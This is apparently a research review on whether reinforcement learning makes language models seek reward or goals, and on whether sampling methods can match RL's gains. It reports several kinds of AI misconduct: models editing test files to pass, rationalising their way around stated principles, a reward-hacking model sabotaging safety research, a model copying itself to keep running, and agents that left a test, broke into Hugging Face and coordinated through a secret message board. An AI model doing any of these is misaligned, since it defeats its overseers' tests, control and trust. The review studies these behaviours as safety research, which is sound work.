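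To check the method on models with known leanings, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please the user appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

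A harder check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward-hack. Redwood used RL on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Redwood had independently come to suspect that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more.

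These before-and-after pairs are in one way better evidence about cause than the o3 run, because the effect appeared in two different models and the researchers know which behaviour the training rewarded. But that behaviour was cheating. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for fooling its tests makes it attend to graders in general, but it doesn't show whether RL on sound tasks does the same.

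The failed replication by vigji, mentioned earlier, bears on that question because Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from before and after ordinary RLVR. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the measure worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just reflect a poor set-up. Olmo's RLVR may also have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. For now, the evidence for a rise over ordinary capability training comes from o3.

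### Acting on beliefs about the grader, and why

A model might seek approval as an end in itself, or use approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding retraining. The second is more alarming, but both produce the same gap, so even a large gap doesn't show which aim a model has. When the o3 reasoning first circulated, a common reaction was that the late checkpoint was only seeking reward on the task in front of it, which would be less worrying. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the Apollo researchers said they thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is". By the end of capabilities-focused RL, the model's reasoning about oversight was so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI researchers also couldn't tell whether it thought it was in training.

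Anthropic has looked for grader awareness in its models' internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of it in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Researchers also suppressed this awareness in Claude Fable 5, according to its system card, which a reader quotes under the LessWrong post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The model then earned less reward in training environments, so the awareness had been affecting its behaviour. But the effects of suppressing it were "primarily superficial", mostly changes in style and presentation, and no serious misbehaviour emerged.

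If Fable 5 had behaved well only because it expected a grader, suppressing that expectation should have made it behave badly. It didn't, which counts against applying the o3 result directly to released models. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and Fable 5 is a finished product. However, the suppression may have been incomplete.

### How a trait spreads without anyone rewarding it

A grader gap shows that a tendency grew, but not which part of the training made it grow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that splits the change in a trait during RL into the separate training pressures behind it and quantifies each one. The team tested it on several RL pipelines and models. They want these numbers so that developers can remove the pressure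 that makes a bad trait more common, instead of training against the trait after it appears.

Related work borrows an equation from evolutionary biology. The Price equation gives the change in the average level of a trait T in a population where individuals leave different numbers of offspring w. When offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it is

$$\Delta \bar{T} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, T)}{\bar{w}}$$

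so a trait spreads if it goes along with success, whether or not it causes it. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts include a look at the grading script, and that those attempts succeed 30% of the time, against 20% for the rest. The average success rate is 0.24 and the covariance is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.024. If training copied each attempt in proportion to its reward, the share that look at the script would rise by 0.024/0.24, or 10 points, to 50%. GRPO moves the model in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

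*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on a policy small enough to calculate exactly. The reward depended on the hidden quality of each action, and the researchers gave actions a trait that correlated with quality but played no part in the reward. Under GRPO, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched the change. As with Turner's red object, training selects for whatever correlates with reward. If honest attempts succeed more often than dishonest ones, training will make honesty more common too, so the danger depends on which traits correlate with success in the tasks developers use.

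The starting point matters as well. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), recent industry reports had found most safety-relevant behaviours already in place after supervised fine-tuning, before RL begins. Beam's developers agree that the fine-tuned model is a useful guide, but found that RL can change dramatically how common a behaviour is. In their account of GRPO, a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of attempts, with average advantage Ā, gains weight in each batch of

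$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A habit present in 1% of attempts therefore needs fifty times the advantage of one present in 50% to gain as much. The developers predicted the effects of RL better by combining how common a behaviour was beforehand with how much the reward favoured it. On this picture imitation supplies the repertoire and reward changes the proportions, so asking which stage is to blame for a behaviour may have no single answer.

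*Physics of RL* offers a hypothesis, based on a toy mathematical model, for why reward would favour thinking about graders. As training tasks become more varied, reward would increasingly favour general strategies, such as working out what the grader checks, over habits that suit only one kind of task. No one has yet confirmed this in a trained model, but developers keep making training tasks more varied.

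### From one trained habit to others

In several experiments, researchers train a model to have a known habit and look for side effects. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. For example, they rewarded it for always choosing the safe option in a series of gambles, or always the risky one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses per question, and they trained it towards the best and away from the worst. Then they tested it with written principles that required the opposite choice.

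The models increasingly disobeyed the principles while arguing that they were following them. One model, trained to be safe and then told to maximise its payoff, chose a guaranteed prize over a possible treasure. Its stated reason was that the prize was the highest available reward because it offered "the certainty of finding unique mindfulness tools". The models had no principles to argue around during training, so the excuses appeared when the principles conflicted with that training. Baum's analysis predicts this kind of motivated reasoning, which people can examine in these models.

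Howe and Carroll's result is weaker evidence against RL than it looks, because they had no comparison model that learned the same choices by imitation. They cite concurrent work by Chua and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers also led reasoning models to play down danger. A model with any strong habit may rationalise when told to break it. The scores also came from another language model, which overcounted rationalisation. After the first round in one setting, nearly 60% of answers still followed the principles, but the judge rated only 45% of the reasoning as mostly genuine.

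In a November 2025 study of reward hacking in production RL, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves in unrelated ways. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave elsewhere, even attempting to sabotage safety research. After standard RLHF with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

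When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not develop. The model was rewarded for cheating in both cases, so reward for results can't by itself explain the wider misbehaviour. What cheating implied about the model in each case seems to have mattered, and a model presumably learns such associations from text. This fits Bengio's view, which blames both imitation and reward, better than the view that only reward is dangerous.

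*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* addresses part of the objection that Anthropic's model had been told how to cheat. The study trained models with RL in four games, each with a different kind of loophole, such as a reward they could tamper with or a test they marked themselves. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, however, describes an RL-only set-up in which models learned to hack but did not become badly misaligned in other ways. One reader suggested that the internet now contains many accounts of coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so a newer model that learns to cheat may come to resemble those agents instead of a villain. The reader thought this unlikely for gpt-oss but possible for Kimi. If so, the same RL could have different effects depending on how recent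 the pretraining data is.

### Reasoning models against ordinary chatbots

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that tests directly for instrumental goals such as self-preservation, which none of the experiments above does. They used it to compare reasoning models such as o1 with models whose RL was mainly RLHF. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. The reasoning models showed such behaviour consistently more often.

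A reading group found the design of *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer and Instrumental Goals* (2025) unconvincing as a test of RL. The paper compares existing models and trained none of its own, so it could not control for other differences between them. It compares o1 with GPT-4o, which is probably but not certainly the model o1 is based on. It includes o1-mini without GPT-4o-mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any reasoning counterpart. The group considered only DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1 a clean comparison, because DeepSeek has said that R1 is built on V3.

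Even that pair differs in more than RL for reasoning, since R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning and preference-based rewards. Comparing R1-Zero with its base model would isolate the effect of RL better, but a base model only continues documents, which makes it awkward to test for goals.

The group also noticed that some prompts encouraged the behaviour, for instance by hinting at an unofficial solution. A model that takes the hint may just be following instructions, and reasoning models are often better at noticing hints. Ability is a separate confound, because a weaker model might never come up with a fairly clever idea like copying itself to a second machine to keep earning money, whatever its leanings.

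An experiment could settle most of this by training one copy of a base model with RL and another by imitation until both solved the same share of hard problems, then giving both the same tools and the same opportunities to cheat or resist shutdown. The imitation data would have to come from people or from some other source that RL had not shaped. Neither InstrumentalEval nor the o3 study makes this comparison, and it would be expensive, since nobody knows whether the copy trained by imitation could catch up. Until someone tries it, most of the data fit both the critic's view that RL makes models goal-seeking and the sceptic's view that being capable does.

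### The Hugging Face incident

In the best-known case, which Baum set out to explain, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during internal tests rather than a controlled study. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* appeared in August, on the same day as a 91-page analysis by Redwood and the evaluator METR. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and their analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board.

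The incident is strong evidence that current agents can persist. The agents involved kept going through a long series of steps that nobody had asked for, cooperated with one another, and treated the boundary of the test as another obstacle. Before the incident, critics of RL could only argue that such behaviour was likely.

The attack is poor evidence about whether RL was the cause. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's explanation that the attack was mainly the work of an internal research model "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work" and to collaborate with other agents. The developers wanted persistence, so its appearance doesn't show that RL produces it as an unwanted side effect. The agents were also taking a test of hacking skill, in which finding a way into a system is often the right answer. And there was no equally capable version of the model, trained without RL, that took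 the same test and stayed inside the test environment.

It is also unclear from the incident what the agents were trying to achieve. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) cites it as a case of reward hacking with real-world consequences, which would mean the agents broke in to get a better score. But an agent trying only to complete the task, without considering a grader, could have done the same thing. OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat includes changes to both pretraining and RL, so the company does not seem to regard RL as the only place to intervene.

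## What does reinforcement learning add that the pretrained model lacks?

If RL only makes a model more likely to do what its base model could already do, another method might bring out the same abilities without rewarding results. But if RL builds new abilities, a developer who gives it up has to find them elsewhere or go without. On mathematics, most of the gain from RL seems to come from abilities the base model already had. The evidence that RL adds new abilities is stronger for tasks that combine several skills or take many steps that depend on earlier ones.

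### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RL brings out existing abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR on mathematics. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a training run the team ran itself, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

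RL can raise a model's average pass@1 while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose, hypothetically, that a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, since its chance of solving the harder one is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.994, but the RL model still solves only one. GRPO may encourage this pattern. If it samples eight attempts at a time on the harder problem, about 85% of the groups contain no success and provide no training signal, while updates from other problems continue to change the model.

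A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning. For 24 out of 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model answered correctly, at least one of its solutions was sound. The pattern also held for code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. Imitating a stronger model had added abilities that RL on a model's own attempts had not.

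The claim that an ability is "already in" the base model is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts even a very weak one would eventually write any given proof. As with Codex, something also has to pick out the right attempt, so a base model with a high pass@256 can't yet replace an RL model with a high pass@1.

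### Training for longer

The models in that comparison may have had too little RL. In a 2025 Nvidia project called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. They periodically reset the reference copy used in the KL penalty and took other steps to keep the model's attempts varied. They reported that the trained model solved problems its starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

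*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included people who had worked on ProRL, retested ProRL's models on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. In a typical result, on a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both solved every question with 2,048 attempts. On a few other kinds of puzzle, ProRL's model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

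Prolonged RL added some new successes, but it lost more than three for each one it gained. The comparison is also weak evidence about a true base model, because ProRL started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL.

Whether RL narrows or widens the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend on the training recipe and the starting model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary RLVR lowered the pass@256 of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME by 13.3 points, while RL with a curriculum, which usually means ordering tasks by difficulty, raised it by 12.2. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME by 24.4 points.

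### Learning when to take a step

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the benefit of RL using the base model's own abilities. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to write that kind of sentence when added to its activations.

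They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where the two models favour different next tokens, a classifier uses the reasoning model's internal activity to pick a kind of step, and the hybrid adds the matching vector. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between base model and reasoning model for four models trained by RL, but 11% for four distilled models. The RL hybrids intervened on only 5 to 12% of tokens. When the researchers picked the kind of step at random, recovery in two of the RL pairs fell from about 77% to between 20 and 28%.

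Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. The average recovery slightly overstates the method's success. For the two largest RL models, recovery was between 49 and 60% on the two harder mathematics sets, so much of their gain remains unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that the vectors were poor. The hybrid also depends on RL throughout, because an RL-trained model supplies the timing and its outputs were the training target for the vectors.

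### Combining skills

The best evidence that RL adds new ability comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know what the model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model what individual functions do to a string of characters. They then used RL on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to work out combinations it had never seen, including longer chains than any in its RL training. Next-token training on the same data did not teach it to do this. In an accompanying blog post, Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up with RL-trained models in pass@k only on tasks where the base models already do well.

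The RL problems had to require combining functions, because a model that practised only single functions got good at those but still failed to chain them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same in mathematics, where models that often scored above 69% on each of two skills could rarely solve problems that needed both. Training on combined problems works much better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model got 69% of three-part problems right after RL on problems made by joining two together, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

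Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's chains to three to five parts only if its fine-tuning data had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL gave no improvement, even though the model had every individual skill. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit with Sudoku in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles, and RL alone didn't help, as one would expect when there are no successes to reinforce. After they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions that each included backtracking from five dead ends, RL raised its accuracy to 28.9%.

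Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining, by training a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. They then used GRPO to reward it for reducing a string to the correct single letter. Two of the rules might let it replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". During RL, the model began to replace "bae" with "a" in one move. It had never seen this shortcut, which is valid because it gives the same result as applying the two rules in turn. On the hardest problems, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts, while the RL model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

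The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, much as STaR does. The model improved faster at first and then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain invalid moves, and fine-tuning trains the model to repeat those too. GRPO also trains the model on failed attempts, so it makes moves less likely if they are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

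The team saw a similar result when it trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The trained model used one kind of shortcut that neither its demonstrations nor its RL problems had required, and it did so correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

These shortcuts are new procedures in a fairly clear sense, but the experiment was designed to require them. The hard problems were hard because the ordinary solution didn't fit into the 256 tokens the model could write. With more room, the pretrained model might have solved some of them with the ordinary solution. RL also never reliably produced the shortcuts when the pretraining data rarely included several reductions in a row.

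### Changing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a base model's text has to change before it performs like an RL-trained model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then tried to reproduce that gain in the base model by intervening as it generated text.

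Their main method, RL-Replace, produces a response one token at a time:

1. The base model and the RL model both process the text so far, and each assigns probabilities to the next token.
2. If both have the same most probable token, the base model samples the next token as usual.
3. If their most probable tokens differ, the method inserts the RL model's.
4. Both models continue from the resulting text.

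The base and RL models differed at about 4% of token positions. Using the RL model's token at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, this method recovered at least 86% of the gain in each of three pairs of models. Power sampling, which sharpens the base model's probabilities, recovered at most 27%.

All 1,920 responses written this way began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. The researchers therefore forced the base model to start with "Alright" and let it write the rest on its own. That one word recovered 35% of the gain. It may cue the base model to continue with a particular kind of text from its training, though the experiment doesn't establish why it works.

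| What the researchers did to the base model | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00% |
| Forced it to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Forced "Alright", then used its own most probable token wherever the models differed | 14.74% |
| RL-Replace | 18.44% |
| Forced "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% |
| (The RL model, for comparison) | 19.32% |

The later replacements add another 5.2 points on top of "Alright", more than half of the whole gain. When the researchers used the base model's most likely token in the places where the models differ, instead of sampling at random, they got only 1.5 of those 5.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the RL model's particular tokens, not from removing the randomness.

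Reflective words are the most visible of these. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, so the researchers tried inserting the word into the base model's responses by fixed rules. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section right after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. Another forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. Under that rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Pausing to check helps when something has gone wrong, but a fixed rule also interrupts reasoning that was going well.

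The team examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Almost three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were openings, pauses or other reflective words.

RL therefore changes only a small share of the tokens, and the base model can continue competently from those supplied by the RL-trained model. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to get the same reasoning without RL, since the base model can write most of the text itself. But RL training was needed to find the right tokens, and RL-Replace has to run the RL-trained model at every step to get them. The experiment shows where the gain occurs but doesn't provide a way to produce it without RL.

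A sparse change can also have large effects. RL-Replace responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice as many as the base model's, so 4% is about 250 tokens per response. Each of these tokens affects everything written after it, and they could include many decisions about whether to keep going or try a trick. Zhang and colleagues studied accuracy and did not test for goal-seeking.

Their results complicate the pass@k debate. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. RL-Replace solved 67.5%, clearly more than the RL model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A model can apparently get most of RL's accuracy without losing as much variety.

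### Larger models and longer tasks

All these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. The same is true of *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, which covers 20 released RL models on physics and mathematics. The RL models improved on the reasoning models they started from mainly by finishing within the token limit more often and by being right more consistently. They rarely solved a problem that the starting model had missed in all eight tries. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is about twenty times larger than the largest of these models, and outsiders can't repeat the test on the leading closed models because their developers don't release the base versions.

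There is more evidence on tool use. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up that person's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 of these and the RL model solved 81. The researchers call this a genuine expansion, but the RL model solved only five questions that the base model missed, and it missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five.

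Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found stronger evidence that RL adds something the base model lacks. They used four interactive benchmarks, including coding over several turns and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. The RL models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, but their advantage shrank or disappeared when the models could take only a few turns.

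To find out why, the team put Qwen3-4B and its RL-trained version in identical situations and scored their next actions. The RL model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of those in the game. Right after a mistake inserted by the researchers, it chose better 67.3% of the time in coding and 65.7% in the game. It also did better late in a run. RL had taught the model to recover from mistakes and keep going, but had not improved its typical step.

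Small differences of this kind compound over a long task. If a model takes an acceptable step 80% of the time and the task needs 30 in a row, it succeeds about once in 800 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in five. A base model can therefore be likely to take each step of a long solution and still almost never produce the whole solution. Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this in terminal tasks, where the RL model's individual actions were fairly typical of the base model, but its complete successful runs were far more probable under the RL model.

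For long tasks, then, replacing RL by drawing more samples from the base model quickly comes to require a lot of compute. The result also matters for the critics' argument, because recovering from setbacks and carrying on is close to the persistence they expect RL to strengthen. The step-by-step tests cover one small model on two tasks, but they suggest that it may be hard to get RL's benefits for agents without the persistence that worries the critics.

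## Can better sampling from a pretrained model replace reinforcement learning?

A developer could seek RL's gains without RL by changing how they sample answers from the base model, with no further training. On moderately hard mathematics, this recovers part of RL's gain but takes more compute per answer. On hard competition problems, it has so far shown little benefit.

### Sharpening whole answers

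The best-known method is power sampling, from Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). A base model gives every possible answer x a probability p(x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Power sampling tries to draw answers from a sharper distribution,

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method needs no checker and no training. It assumes that the answers to which a base model assigns the highest probability are also more often right.

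Developers already sharpen a model's output by lowering its temperature, which raises the probabilities of the next token to a power, rescales them, and moves on to the following token. That gives a different result. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.6, split over three continuations of 0.2 each, and opening B has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Sharpening token by token with α = 4 gives

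$$P(A) = \frac{0.6^4}{0.6^4 + 0.4^4} = \frac{0.1296}{0.1552} \approx 0.84$$

while sharpening whole answers gives

$$P(B) = \frac{0.4^4}{3 \times 0.2^4 + 0.4^4} = \frac{0.0256}{0.0304} \approx 0.84$$

A low temperature picks A because A is the likelier first step. Power sampling picks B because B leads to the likeliest complete answer.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, use a similar example to explain why this might help with reasoning. An imaginary model is asked for 2 + 2. With ordinary sampling, it guesses 60% of the time and plans 40% of the time. Guessing gives the right answer 55% of the time and planning 95%, so the model is right 71% of the time overall. Its accuracy rises to 74% at a low temperature and 86% with power sampling. Power sampling does better because it favors planning, which leads to one dominant answer, while guessing splits its probability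 between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Rewriting and accepting

Nobody can compute the sum in the denominator, because it runs over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid the sum by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio of two probabilities, in which the denominator cancels.

1. The base model writes a block of text, 192 tokens long in the main experiments, at a low temperature.
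2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha \, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha \, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x.

4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds another block and the process repeats. Later rounds can still change earlier blocks.

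The q terms correct for the model proposing some rewrites more often than others. If the base model wrote its rewrites at its ordinary temperature, the fraction would simplify to (p(x′)/p(x))^(α−1). With α = 4, the algorithm would keep a rewrite that is half as probable as the old text one time in eight. Keeping a less probable text some of the time stops the process from getting stuck on the first decent answer. With unlimited rounds, the results would follow the sharpened distribution exactly.

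### The original results

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on MATH-500, HumanEval (the 164 programming problems from the Codex paper) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing scores about 25%. Each figure is the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one final answer per question.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
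| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on code. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, provided 19.4 of the 25.2 points that the mathematics model gained on MATH-500. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so the coding comparison tests how well that training carried over to code, not what RL on code could achieve.

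The coding scores also seem to depend heavily on how a team runs the test. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.0% on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling, which is nearly twice Karan and Du's figure and higher than the GRPO model's score. The mathematics results are more reliable, since both teams measured 49.8% for that model on MATH-500.

### The same method on harder problems

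Zhang and colleagues, whose token-replacement experiments showed that RL changes little of the text, also tested power sampling in October 2026. They kept α = 4 and ten rounds per block, and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.35 to 3.5 points, but they still scored about ten points below the RL-trained versions.

These gains are much smaller than the original 20 to 25 points partly because the comparison is stricter. Karan and Du's baseline used a temperature of 1, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.6 and excluded very improbable tokens, which already sharpened their baseline somewhat. Power sampling also made the 4-billion-parameter model more consistent, but it didn't expand the range of problems the model could solve. Over eight runs, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and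 408 with standard sampling.

On AIME problems there was no consistent gain:

| Model | Test | Most probable token each time | Standard sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 16.67% | 10.00% | 9.58% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 23.33% | 20.83% | 20.42% |

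The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Language models often assign high probability to repeated phrases, so a method that searches for probable text may get stuck in loops. On hard problems, the base model's most likely answer is also usually wrong, and sharpening makes that wrong answer more common. Ten rounds per block may be too few for texts this long, so the result doesn't rule out a better sampler.

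### Does sharpening help, or just selection?

A better sampler may not be the solution either. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that existing samplers never get close to the sharpened distribution. Changing α barely changes the samplers' output, and in practice they keep only the most probable candidates.

The simplest way to do that is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a scoring rule picks one. Talwar and colleagues used the base model's probability, averaged over tokens, as the score, with N = 16. They also tried a variant that compares unfinished answers every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling and 63.1% at a low temperature. Best-of-16 reached 67.2%, the variant reached 70.0%, and Power-SMC, a faster power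 sampler that Azizi and colleagues designed, reached 70.6%. The two cruder methods recovered nearly all of Power-SMC's gain over ordinary sampling. On GPQA, best-of-16 slightly beat Power-SMC for all three models tested.

Azizi and colleagues found that Power-SMC beat best-of-64 in all six of their comparisons, including by 71.5% to 67.0% on MATH-500 with the same model. But their best-of-64 chose only among finished answers, and its score almost matches Talwar's 67.2%. The two sets of results are consistent if most of the extra benefit comes from dropping weak candidates before they finish, which Power-SMC also does.

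To test the sharpened distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, this gave the best results of any method they tried, with 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA. The base model, however, collapsed into giving answers that were far too short. This happened because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If every token has probability 0.9, a 50-token answer is 194 times as probable as a 100-token one, and sharpening with α = 4 makes it more than a billion times as probable. Normally the larger number of possible long answers makes up for this difference, but after sharpening it no longer does. The samplers avoided the problem only because they did not sample accurately from the sharpened distribution.

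Majority voting is another low-compute alternative. Ji and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 16 answers to each MATH-500 problem and took the most common result. This scored 78.9%, slightly above the GRPO model's 78.5%. However, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that combining voting with power sampling lowered accuracy in seven of nine tests, by up to 18.5 points. The example with openings A and B shows how this can happen. If A's three continuations are different routes to the right answer and B is a single common mistake, voting usually picks the right answer from ordinary samples but the mistake from sharpened ones.

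### How many attempts stand in for RL

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, asked how large a sampling budget a base model needs to match its RL-trained version. They gave both models up to 16 attempts per problem and compared their pass@k. The base model could use various methods, including tree search and power sampling. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the RL model scored higher under all 24 ordinary sampling settings when each model had four attempts or fewer. With 16 attempts, the base model matched or beat it under 13 of the 24.

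The researchers summarise the exchange rate as

$$N_{\text{base}} \approx a \, N_{\text{RL}}^{\,b}$$

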